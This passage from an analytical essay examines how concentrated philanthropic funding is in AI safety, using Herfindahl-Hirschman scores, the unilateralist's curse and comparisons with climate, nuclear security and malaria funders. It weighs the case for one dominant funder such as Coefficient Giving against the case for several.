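Rival donors could therefore protect a group that investigates one company, since at least one of them would have no financial reason to object. They offer much less protection to a group that wants to slow the whole industry. Financial interest doesn't determine what donors do. Tallinn, for example, favours speed limits and off-switches for AI despite having invested in Anthropic. But a group arguing for such limits would be safer with at least one large funder who owns no AI shares.

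An intermediary can make a grantee less dependent on a donor with a stake in the findings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all back the pooled fund of Britain's AI Security Institute. If a public body chooses the projects, a researcher who criticises one of those companies does not have to ask that company for the next grant. The companies can still stop contributing, as the Energy Foundation's founders could, but punishing one researcher this way would mean cutting support for every researcher in the fund.

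Epoch AI got nearly all of its larger published donations from Coefficient Giving, but OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and got access to many of the problems and solutions. The contract barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the time OpenAI announced a new model's high score on the test, in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know OpenAI was involved. Epoch later said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

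## Intellectual diversity: how many approaches get tried

*Intellectual diversity* is the range of assumptions, methods and solutions in a field at one time. A field can lack it even if every grantee is free to criticise its funder, because they may all be working on the same idea. In AI safety, one assumption is that AI systems could escape human control, one method is to study what happens inside a model, and one solution is a treaty that limits the size of new models. A field can be diverse in one respect and uniform in another, as when ten groups propose different solutions that all rest on the same doubtful assumption.

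The number of grantees is a poor guide to intellectual diversity, because fifty groups may all be testing AI models for dangerous abilities while a single university department contains five rival theories. The sex, race or nationality of a field's staff does not measure intellectual diversity either. People with different backgrounds may bring different ideas, but they may also have learned the same ones at the same few universities. Fairness is a separate reason to recruit more widely, but advocates in nuclear policy often rely on a "business case", which holds that more diverse teams perform better. Reitmann's *Scientific Case for Diversity* (2024) argues that this simple claim does not hold up.

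### One funder with ten approaches

The number of funders can also mislead, because a field with one funder can support more varied work than a field with ten. Suppose a field has $10 million a year and ten rival approaches. If one funder gives $1 million to each approach, the HHI is 10,000 when calculated by funder and 1,000 when calculated by approach. If ten funders each give $1 million to the same approach, the two scores are reversed.

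An HHI for approaches depends on how the analyst sorts the work into categories. Someone who counts tests for biological and cyber risks as two approaches will find more diversity than someone who counts them as one. The index also does not measure how different the approaches are from each other.

A field whose only funder backs ten approaches is fragile, because a single board meeting could end nine of them. It also needs a funder willing to pay for work that its own staff think will probably fail, which is unusual. Several funders can produce variety without intending to, as long as they judge proposals differently. If each funder has a 10 per cent chance of backing an unusual approach, that approach has a 10 per cent chance of getting any money in a field with one funder, and a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) in a field with ten funders who decide independently. If all ten follow the same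 adviser, the chance falls back to 10 per cent.

### The division of cognitive labour

Philosophers of science study the similar problem of how researchers should divide themselves among competing ideas. Philip Kitcher gave this problem its modern form in 1990, as Avin explains in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019). In Kitcher's models, a research community can do better when its members want credit as well as truth, because some of them then pursue less popular ideas to get credit.

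Suppose ten researchers are looking for a treatment and have two approaches to try. If all ten work on the more promising one, they have a 60 per cent chance of success. If seven do, the chance falls only to 55 per cent, and the other three have a 20 per cent chance with the less promising approach. If the two results are independent, the chance that at least one approach works is 1 − 0.45 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. The researchers are therefore more likely to find a treatment if they split up, even though they all agree on which approach is more promising.

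The desire for credit can lead researchers to split between the two approaches. When all ten work on the promising approach and share the credit equally, each can expect 6 per cent of the credit for a treatment. A researcher with a 10 per cent chance of succeeding alone on the other approach would do better to switch. But if three researchers had only a 5 per cent chance with the less promising approach, splitting up would lower the community's overall chance to 57 per cent, and all ten should stay together.

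Researchers can switch approaches only if somebody funds them. Avin points out that in earlier models scientists choose their own projects, whereas in practice funders choose which projects go ahead. Philosophers disagree about how funders should choose. Michael Polanyi thought in 1962 that reviewers should insist on plausible proposals to keep out "cranks and dabblers", even if that meant occasionally losing an original one. Donald Gillies thinks losing a rare great idea does more harm than funding some bad ones, and has proposed picking grants at random.

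### Avin's simulation

Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tested such rules in a computer simulation that represents a research topic as a map. Each square is a possible project, neighbouring squares are similar projects, and a square's height is the value of what the project would discover. The simulation places scientists and hills of random size at random on the map. A map of 100 by 100 squares has 100 hills and 50 scientists.

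Each scientist has a grant that lasts two to seven years. When it ends, the scientist adds the project's value to the field's total and tries to move to the highest neighbouring square. To get a new grant, the scientist has to compete with newcomers, who propose projects at random places on the map. About one candidate in five succeeds. Avin ran the simulation for 50 years at a time under five funding rules:

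| Rule | Whom the funder chooses | What the rule represents |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Candidates on the highest squares anywhere | An ideal funder who knows every project's value |
| Best visible | Candidates on the highest squares near past or current projects | Peer review |
| Lottery | Candidates at random | Random selection |
| Old boys | The original scientists only | A field closed to newcomers |
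| Triage | Half by "best visible", half by lottery among more distant candidates | A mixed system |

Under peer review, the funder can judge only projects within two squares of one that somebody has tried. Avin compared this limit with a study by Boudreau and colleagues, who found that reviewers gave the highest scores to proposals in which about half the key terms were new. Scores dropped steeply once more than 70 per cent were new.

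The value of a project's square falls to zero once the project is finished, since nobody can make the same discovery twice. In a fuller version of the simulation, a major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and creates a new hill somewhere else.

The lottery and triage generally produced more valuable discoveries than peer review on maps of 100 by 100 squares or more. Peer review kept renewing the grants of scientists in familiar territory, while the lottery brought in newcomers who started in neglected areas. In the fuller version, the lottery did about as well as the ideal funder on large maps. Peer review improved when Avin let the funder see further, but triage kept an advantage even at four or five squares.

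All of these simulated fields have only one funder, so the HHI by funder is 10,000 in every run, and the differences between runs come from the funder's rule, not from the concentration of money. This supports the thought experiment by showing that a single funder can get a wide range of work done if it chooses grants in the right way. It doesn't show whether several funders would do better.

Some of the simulation's assumptions favour exploration. New hills can appear far from the old ones, which rewards newcomers. All scientists are also equally skilled, so the funder loses nothing by replacing an experienced one. Avin acknowledges both points and warns against basing policy on a single idealised model.

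Avin's map also has no harmful projects, since the worst ones discover nothing. AI safety funders worry that some research could make AI more dangerous. Campos and Schiff mention in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Lightcone Infrastructure closed one of its main programmes because of serious doubts about whether it had done more good than harm. One concern was that it had helped speed up AI progress. A lottery that ignored such risks could do damage, so a funder could first exclude proposals that look harmful and then choose at random among the rest.

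### Worldview diversification

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) set out the policy that Coefficient Giving (then called the Open Philanthropy Project) has for dividing money between conflicting worldviews. A worldview is a set of assumptions about what matters morally and how to bring about change. One of Karnofsky's examples is the moral importance of chickens. Some people think chickens hardly matter compared with humans, which would mean that campaigns against factory farming do almost no good. Others would give chickens at least 1 to 10 per cent as much weight as humans, in which case these campaigns could do far more good per dollar than health programmes.

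*Worldview Diversification*, which sets out Coefficient Giving's current policy, recognises four worldviews. One emphasises measurable gains in health and wellbeing, especially for poor people. The others give priority to preventing global catastrophes, to scientific and technological progress, and to including animals. Coefficient Giving says it has no neutral way to decide which is right. It also argues that each worldview offers a limited number of excellent grants, so a funder that put everything into one would end up making weaker grants there while missing better ones elsewhere. It does not use a formula to divide its funding among the worldviews.

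This policy divides money between causes, not between approaches to the same cause. AI safety falls mainly under the worldview concerned with catastrophes, so Coefficient Giving could follow the policy and still fund only one approach to AI safety. The argument about running out of excellent grants would apply within AI safety too, but the policy does not require anyone to use it there.

Coefficient Giving also says that working on several causes attracts staff with different perspectives, who guard against "intellectual blind spots". That should help with mistakes that some staff can see, but it is less likely to help with mistakes they all make, because people who reject the organisation's basic approach are unlikely to apply for jobs there. Coefficient Giving had already been working on several causes for years when it was slow to expand its technical safety grants.

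It has also paid outsiders to challenge its views. In March 2023 it launched an essay contest for arguments that might change its estimates of when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Schukraft (2023) reported that the contest drew 135 entries and paid the winners between $25,000 and $50,000 each. The Forecasting Research Institute received a separate $75,000 prize for work on existential risk.

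The winning entries tended to be more sceptical of AI risk than the staff were, but Schukraft would not say the entries had moved the judges' views "a ton". The judges may already have considered the best objections, or may have assessed them using the assumptions the entrants were questioning. A prize also buys much less diversity than a grant, because it pays for an essay, while a sceptical research group would need years of funding.

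### The culture of AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that several overlapping communities in AI safety have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. These communities formed around effective altruism (using evidence and reasoning to do the most good), longtermism (giving great weight to the distant future) and the study of risks to humanity's existence.

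*From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) concludes that newcomers who don't share the founding ideas about existential risk still have to pass through institutions that those ideas have shaped. Starting in spring 2022, the researchers identified the research, fellowships, community-building and new institutions that funders were paying for, then described the overall picture. They also read the founding texts on existential risk. They concentrated on online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, some of which offered up to $1 million.

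Starting from funded work helps show what funders like, but it tends to miss rejected proposals and people who never applied. The study also does not cover neighbouring communities in depth, such as AI ethics, which focuses on present harms like biased decisions. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether AI safety is unusually uniform or most young fields look similar. Ahmed raised the possibility of an "epistemic monoculture", in which one set of ideas crowds out the others, but did not claim to have found one.

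The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday about power in AI. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Reviewers who shared the authors' concerns may have been less likely to challenge their conclusions.

The study also contains some evidence against blaming a single dominant funder. In 2022 AI safety gained another large donor, the FTX Future Fund, backed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune. Ahmed and colleagues write that many of its grants strengthened the same communities and spread their influence. If so, its arrival made funding less concentrated without making ideas much more varied, which is close to the case of ten funders who all back one approach. But some recipients didn't share the donor's beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix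 that computer science professors used the fund's money to take time off from teaching and thought of it as just another grant.

### Disagreement within AI safety

Interviews with people in the field suggest more disagreement. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, which research would do most to prevent one and what mistakes the community had made. It asked them to give their own views instead of deferring to others, and found more opposition to the standard views than the interviewer expected. The sample is small, and FAR.AI, which published the results, is part of the field and gets most of its known funding from Coefficient Giving.

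Campos and Schiff describe deep disagreements about strategy. Some people want to use advanced language models to automate safety research, while others think this could backfire and want to pause development of more powerful models. People also disagree about whether OpenAI and Anthropic have made the world safer by working on safety or more dangerous by speeding up AI progress.

Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, funded both sides of these disputes. It supported MIRI, whose founder Eliezer Yudkowsky favours a pause in AI development, and gave $30 million to OpenAI. A dominant funder can therefore back rival approaches in practice.

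These accounts are compatible with Ahmed and colleagues' because they mostly concern different kinds of diversity. People who disagree about pausing AI may still agree that it could kill everyone and that preventing this is among the most important things they could do. The field seems fairly uniform in its basic assumptions and more varied in its methods and solutions.

AI safety's shared assumptions are older than Coefficient Giving's dominance. MIRI dates from 2000 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005. According to Campos and Schiff, the two wrote most of the early influential articles on AI risk, when the field relied on a small group of private donors. *Intellectual Diversity in AI Safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the field's uniformity partly to the few people who first drew attention to the subject. It also says that newcomers have to accept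 much of a standard reading list to join the field, and warns that people with the same intellectual background are likely to make "correlated mistakes".

Open Philanthropy's arrival may have made AI safety more diverse at first. Campos and Schiff write that from 2015 influence shifted from MIRI's circle to people who were less pessimistic and expected AI to improve more gradually. Karnofsky was one of them, and some of his allies promoted experiments on real AI systems. But by 2023 Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million, which let it spread its own preferences through training, conferences and new organisations, and it probably helped to preserve a culture that others had created.

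### What smaller AI safety funders support

Jaan Tallinn's stated priorities for SFF include restricting AI through speed limits, certification of data centres, liability laws, labelling, committees that can veto projects, and off-switches. He is also interested in AI tools that assist human thinking. The Future of Life Institute, which received a $10 million gift from Elon Musk in 2015, published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Macroscopic Ventures funds work on cooperation between AI systems and on their welfare.

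It is hard to say how much of this work Coefficient Giving would refuse to support, because its grants database shows only what it funds. It has looked for founders to develop technology for checking compliance with AI treaties, so it does not reject every restriction on AI. It differs from Tallinn partly in emphasis, because he treats restricting AI as a goal in itself. The clearest gap is in support for some conservative policy groups, which Good Ventures will not fund.

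SFF and the Future of Life Institute together gave about $42 million in 2025, or 7.5 per cent of the estimated total for the field once the institute's grants are added to that total. Even if they had spent all of it on restricting AI, the sum would have been modest, and SFF also funded other work, including biotechnology. An approach can therefore have committed supporters and still lack the money for a large research programme.

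Public campaigns need less money than laboratory research to have an effect. Campos and Schiff list the pause letter among three events in 2023 that set off major news coverage and intensified the debate about AI risk. A small funder that could not pay for years of research can still bring an idea into public debate this way.

Campos and Schiff also suggest that the field's close ties with AI companies may stop its core organisations from funding work the companies would see as hostile, but they do not name a grant that failed for this reason. Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, is a partial counterexample.

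The best evidence that funder concentration narrowed the range of approaches tried in AI safety is that Coefficient Giving was slow to expand its technical grants, which left a gap too large for other funders to fill. Climate philanthropy was narrow in a different way, because many separate foundations could have funded nuclear power and chose not to.

### N Square's study of the nuclear profession

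In nuclear security, the main funders tried to broaden the field. According to the Ploughshares Fund, it joined MacArthur, Carnegie, Hewlett and the Skoll Global Threats Fund in pooling money to create N Square, hoping it would produce new ideas for eliminating the nuclear threat. Four of the five supplied most of the field's philanthropic money in 2014, when the effort began. A few dominant funders can therefore recognise that their field is too narrow, but they may not succeed in widening it.

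In interviews for *Greater Than* (2019), N Square's study of the profession, many people who work on nuclear threats said they wanted the field to be more inclusive. Most of these comments concerned race, ethnicity and gender, but some interviewees mentioned viewpoints, social class, career background and first-hand experience of the effects of nuclear weapons. Some wanted a more diverse funding base. NTI summarises the report as finding that practitioners widely perceive a "culture of exclusivity".

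The interviews are good evidence that many professionals found the field unwelcoming, but weaker evidence about its range of ideas, because a field could recruit much more widely and still teach everyone the same theory of deterrence. A wish for more funders does not show that having few of them made the field exclusive. N Square also had a reason to emphasise the problem, since its purpose was to bring in new people and ideas.

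N Square calls the nuclear field "insular and fragmented" in European Leadership Network's *Building a new kind of nuclear network*, and says its members work in separate organisations with little contact. Insularity keeps new ideas out, but fragmentation may help intellectual diversity by stopping everyone from settling on the same idea too soon. The advice Avin draws from earlier models of science includes limiting the connections between research groups. The funders wanted nuclear experts to share more of what they learned, which could make the field more efficient without making it more diverse.

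### The malaria memo

Malaria research is a useful comparison because a very large private funder entered a field that already existed. In a memo that became public in February 2008, Arata Kochi, the head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO), complained that the growing dominance of the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation could stifle the diversity of scientists' views (McNeil 2008, *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*). He wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their research funding was linked.

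Kochi argued that if most of the experts on a subject share a funder, they have an interest in protecting one another's projects, and independent peer reviewers become hard to find. Suppose a journal picks three reviewers at random from 20 experts. If one foundation funds 16 of the experts, there is a 49 per cent chance that all three reviewers depend on it, compared with less than 1 per cent if it funds five.

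The Gates Foundation had become a large funder of malaria research. The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008) put its spending since 2000 at about $1.2 billion, or roughly $150 million a year, and compared this with an average of $84 million a year in the 1990s. If the $84 million covered all funders, and the others kept spending at that rate, the foundation's share was about 64 per cent. The true share was probably lower, because other funders may have increased their spending and some of the $1.2 billion may have paid for work other than research.

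The Gates Foundation rejected Kochi's argument, according to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*. Kochi was not a neutral observer, because he also feared that the foundation would take over the WHO's policymaking role, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008) reported. He also disagreed with the foundation's goal of eradicating malaria, arguing in a 2008 news article hosted by IDDO that talk of eradication was counterproductive. Regina Rabinovich, who led the foundation's work on infectious diseases, replied to doubts about the goal by saying that the Gateses knew it would take a long time and would probably require a vaccine.

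There is better evidence that the foundation changed what scientists worked on. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* describes growing interest in tools that would be especially useful for eradication. One was a vaccine that would prevent mosquitoes from passing malaria on, though it would not stop people from getting it. Another was a pill that would cure malaria and block its spread. Researchers were also paying more attention to a form of the disease, common in Asia and South America, that can hide in the body and cause repeated fevers.

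The link to the foundation's goal makes this a fairly clear case of agenda-setting, though scientists disagreed about whether the new priorities were right. It is unclear whether research became less diverse, because eradication funding may have drawn researchers away from other topics, but it also supported work on tools and a type of malaria that had received less attention.

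## The arguments for one large funder and for several

Suppose donors are about to give AI safety another $1 billion a year. They could give it all to Coefficient Giving, doubling its AI safety budget, or set up a second organisation of the same size. On the 2026 projection, the field's total would be about $2.8 billion either way. If Coefficient Giving received the money, its share would rise from 56 to 72 per cent, and the HHI would be about 5,400. If the donors set up a second organisation, it and Coefficient Giving would each have 36 per cent, and the HHI would be about 2,800.

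An adviser to wealthy donors posed this choice in 2026 and preferred two funders. He runs an advisory firm and manages a small global health fund, so he could gain if new donors gave through someone other than Coefficient Giving. He discloses this conflict and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

### The case for a second large funder

The adviser worries that a single programme officer's decision can determine whether a grantee survives. A second funder of similar size would give the grantee another chance, but investigating a proposal twice takes more staff time. Suppose a field has 40 grantmakers who can each investigate ten proposals a year. If they all work for one funder and divide up the proposals, they can cover 400. If they are split between two funders that each investigate every proposal, they can cover only 200. The second investigation is worthwhile if investigators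 often make mistakes, but not if they would nearly always agree.

He also thinks that people in separate organisations are more likely to catch each other's mistakes than colleagues in the same office. Separation may not help if the new funders hire the old funder's staff. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said that the OpenAI Foundation had "hired away" his colleague Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on disease (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). This is one hire, and not for AI safety. The adviser would recruit more widely, for example among the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. These workers would know how to assess an organisation but would have to learn about AI.

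A scandal at a dominant funder could harm nearly every group it supports. Effective altruism's reputation suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its main donors, went to prison for fraud (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). But Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was a new large funder, the kind the adviser wants. Having more funders makes it more likely that one of them will have a scandal, but less likely that a scandal will cut off most of the field's money.

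Several funders can also lose their money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent, but would have guessed higher. If five funders each had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing most of their money, the chance that all five did would be 1 in 100,000. If all five fortunes depended on AI shares, it would be about 10 per cent. AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation are heavily exposed to AI, and Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are too.

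The adviser also doubts that one organisation can be good at both $100,000 and $100 million grants, because the two sizes need different speeds, checks and attitudes to risk. Funders do seem to specialise by grant size. Based on figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving (226 grants), about $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (89 grants) and about $26,000 at Manifund (234 grants).

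But a large funder can change its procedures. Coefficient Giving recently approved an initial $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A new funder's early decisions will probably be worse, because its staff haven't yet seen which of their grants worked. The adviser accepts this as a short-term drawback, but it matters more to people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years, since a new funder may have little time to learn.

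### Economies of scale

A large funder can spread the cost of lawyers, payment systems and research over more grants. Its staff also learn how more organisations work, which helps them compare proposals and introduce grantees to each other. In 2006, Warren Buffett pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation, avoiding the expense of building a similar one. The adviser considers this a mistake, because a second foundation of similar size would have made its own decisions.

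If these savings were large, the biggest funder should move the most money per employee. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* contains little evidence that it does. Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder, expected to give about $14 million in 2026 for each of its 70 AI safety staff. The figure was about $27 million for Longview Philanthropy, $12.5 million for Macroscopic Ventures and $10 million for Schmidt Sciences.

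These comparisons are rough, especially for Longview, whose total is uncertain. Money per employee probably depends more on the size of the grants than on the size of the funder, since a $160 million grant doesn't take 100 times as much work as a $1.6 million one. Money per employee is also a poor measure of whether the grants were any good.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving has more money than its staff can investigate grants for. In a job advertisement, it calls its biggest constraint "people, not funding". *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that other major funders have the same problem. The guide quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, who expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He says that if Coefficient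 Giving hires one fewer person, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Muehlhauser was trying to recruit people when he said this, and Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the guide's author.

Some evidence suggests that more staff would help. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team roughly tripled over about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. One of its grantmakers judged that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the team had not been running out of good projects at $40 million. But the funder was judging its own grants, and how well most of them worked won't be known for years.

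Sceptics of the grantmaker shortage point to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where temporary recommenders distribute tens of millions of dollars after a month or two of work. If they choose well, Coefficient Giving could presumably hire people like them. Part of the difficulty is that Coefficient Giving's staff also recruit founders, which takes longer than judging applications. The shortage also depends on the standards funders set. According to 80,000 Hours, funders struggle to hire because they trust few people with millions of dollars and there is little formal training for the job.

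If AI safety giving doubled from the $1.8 billion projected for 2026, the field would need 18 to 60 more grantmakers at Muehlhauser's rates. If each grantmaker handled $10 million, it would need about 180 more. The adviser sees this as a reason to build new funders, because he doubts any large organisation can more than double its grants in a year. Coefficient Giving may prove him wrong, as its AI safety commitments are on course to nearly triple in 2026.

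The shortage of grantmakers is a weaker argument for a single funder than it first appears, because a grantmaker who leaves Coefficient Giving for a new funder can still investigate grants there. The field loses the time spent setting up the new organisation and duplicating investigations, but it gains a funder that makes its own decisions. The loss is greatest when the new funder needs experienced managers, because they also train other staff.

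### The unilateralist's curse

Having several funders also gives a harmful project more chances to find support. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem in groups where any member can act alone in a way that affects everyone. Even if all the members want the common good and their estimates of an action's value are right on average, the most optimistic member decides whether it happens, and the highest estimate tends to be too high. The winner of an auction often overpays for the same reason.

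One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and had not, but one person was enough, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

If each of *N* funders independently has a probability *p* of backing a project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Suppose each funder has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project and a 60 per cent chance of backing a good one:

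| Independent funders | Good project gets money | Harmful project gets money | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | – |
| 2 | 84% | 10% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 94% | 14% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 99% | 23% | 0.6 |
| 15 | Nearly 100% | 54% | 0.03 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. It shows how much harm the bad project can do, as a multiple of the good project's value, before the added funders do more harm than good. A second funder is worth having unless the bad project's harm would be more than about five times the good project's value. Going from five funders to fifteen hardly helps the good project, which was already almost certain to get money, but more than doubles the bad project's chance of getting it.

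These break-even figures assume one harmful proposal for every good one. With ten good proposals for every harmful one, the figures would be ten times higher, and going from three funders to five would be worthwhile unless the harm was more than about six times the benefit. The adviser expects fewer than fifteen large funders to emerge, perhaps including one for each of Anthropic's seven founders. On these numbers, the first few would matter much more than the rest.

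Nobody has measured how often AI safety funders back harmful projects. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted paying for advocacy that caused a political backlash, or for poor research that discredited a promising approach. A single funder makes such mistakes too, possibly with larger grants. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI may be an example.

#### When funders think alike

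The figures in the table depend on funders deciding independently. If they all always reached the same decision, extra funders would change nothing. Suppose instead that five funders follow a shared opinion half the time and decide independently the other half. A good project's chance of being funded is then 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 99, or about 80 per cent, and a harmful project's chance is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 23, or about 14 per cent.

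Critics object that new funders would think like Coefficient Giving and so add little diversity, and that one of them might back a harmful project everyone else rejected. These objections therefore can't both apply at full strength. The danger of a harmful project is substantial only if the newcomers think differently from Coefficient Giving, and in that case they might also correct its mistakes.

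Giving every funder a veto creates the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues count as another form of the curse. If a project needs the approval of all five funders and each has a 60 per cent chance of approving it, the project has only an 8 per cent chance of being approved. If a climate group really had to be "validated by everyone", as Edouard Morena put it, it would be in roughly this position.

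#### Deciding with other funders in mind

A funder can reduce the unilateralist's curse without consulting anyone by demanding stronger evidence when others could also fund the project. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a lone decision-maker should act whenever its estimate of a project's value is above zero. With two decision-makers, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 times the typical size of an error, and with four, only if it is above the typical size of an error.

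*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works out a similar strategy using the theory of jury voting. A funder's approval makes a difference only if every other funder refuses, and their refusals are a reason to doubt the project. But if all funders were so cautious that they always refused, their refusals would reveal nothing about the project. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore has each funder approve some of the projects it likes, at random. With fifteen funders who each judge correctly 75 per cent of the time, that share is about 15 per cent. Applying its formulas to that case, with good and harmful projects equally likely, gives these results:

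| Who decides | Good project gets money | Harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 75% | 25% |
| Fifteen, each following its own judgement | Nearly 100% | 99% |
| Fifteen, each allowing for the others' refusals | 82% | 43% |
| Fifteen, by majority vote | 98% | 2% |

Majority voting does far better than a single funder at both tasks. But the calculation assumes that all fifteen funders are equally good at judging every project. In practice, only one or two may understand an unusual proposal, and a vote would then reject it. Funders would do better to use voting only for proposals that could cause serious harm.

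*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the consensus have usually done good. One example is Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted handwashing in hospitals. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice to conform, but suggest that successes may be more memorable than failures. They also accept that acting alone can be useful where people are already too deferential. AI safety may be such a field, because its basic assumptions are fairly uniform.

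### The balance in each field

Dividing 10,000 by a field's HHI gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score. AI safety had the equivalent of about two funders in 2025. Nuclear security had about five to eight in 2014–2020, and American climate philanthropy had about eleven in 2011–2015.

AI safety would therefore benefit most from another independent funder, but a reckless one would probably also do the most damage there. Research meant to make AI safer could make it more powerful or easier to misuse, and nobody could take back a published method. A cautious donor may not prevent this by refusing to fund the research, because investors and AI companies have far more money than donors and can fund it themselves. The unilateralist's curse is a stronger objection to having more funders when only donors would pay for a project, such as a political campaign that turns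 lawmakers against the whole field.

In climate, most grants support policy work, and a bad grant usually wastes money or provokes opposition. The clearest exception is geoengineering. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead and temperatures fall everywhere. Funding research is far from doing that, but a single donor could pay for a field trial that every other funder considers reckless.

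For the rest of climate philanthropy, another funder with the usual views would add little. If the eight *Design to Win* funders acted as a single funder, the field effectively had two or three funders rather than eleven. Even the foundations outside that group made no grants promoting nuclear power, so one funder with different assumptions would add more than several like the existing ones.

Most nuclear security grants pay for research, training and meetings, where a mistake does limited harm. Publishing weapons secrets is an exception. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all kept it secret. Then staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Nuclear funders could jointly screen proposals for dangerous information and make all their other decisions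 separately. Because the field has few large funders and most of its grants are low-risk, it would probably gain from another large funder.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Independent decisions | Dependence on one source of money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New large funders | More | Lower | They need experienced staff |
| Independent regranting budgets | More | Little change | The original donor can end them |
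| Caps on one funder's share | No direct change | Lower | Good projects may go without money |
| Matching grants | Slightly more | Lower | An outside donor's mistake costs more |
| Shared information, separate decisions | Fewer if funders copy each other | No change | Funders may share opinions as well as facts |

#### New money from AI companies

New large funders would address the most problems, and the money for them may now exist. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) uses a TechCrunch estimate to put the charitable commitments of the company and its employees at about $144 billion at the share price on 23 November. About $74 billion of that is in a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The rest is shares that employees have pledged and the company's matching contributions, which reach three to one for longer-serving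 staff.

If 10 per cent of Anthropic employees' donations and the matching money were spent each year, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $700 million a year, nearly as much as all funders other than Coefficient Giving were projected to give in 2026. Both percentages are assumptions, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' separate pledge to give away 80 per cent of their shares was worth $112 billion at the initial share price, but it is "voluntary" and "revocable", according to the company's filing.

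The Public Benefit Fund would not be an independent funder for groups that study Anthropic, because the company owns it outright. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the effects of AI on jobs, not AI safety, as an example of what the fund might support. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees could add more variety as donors if they don't all rely on the same adviser. According to Pollard, Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

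New funders also need staff to choose grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists only two staff for the OpenAI Foundation's AI safety grants, which it estimates at $250 million in 2026. That is $125 million per staff member, about nine times as much as at Coefficient Giving. A funder with so few staff can still make a few very large grants to established groups, but those groups are the most likely to have other funders.

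#### Regranting, caps and matching

Independent regranting budgets are quicker to set up. A large funder gives several people or organisations a budget each and agrees not to overrule their choices. Manifund made its 234 grants in 2025 with one full-time employee, because regrantors outside the organisation chose many of them. Regranting can correct the large funder's blind spots and works especially well for small grants. It doesn't protect grantees if the original donor runs out of money or loses interest, and each additional regrantor could fund a harmful project. The donor can limit that risk by keeping a veto only over grants that could cause serious harm.

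A cap on one funder's share reduces dependence without creating new decision-makers. It works well when other donors are willing to give, but otherwise leaves useful work unfunded. A cap across AI safety in 2025 would have blocked most of Coefficient Giving's grants, but caps will become more practical if Anthropic's employees start giving.

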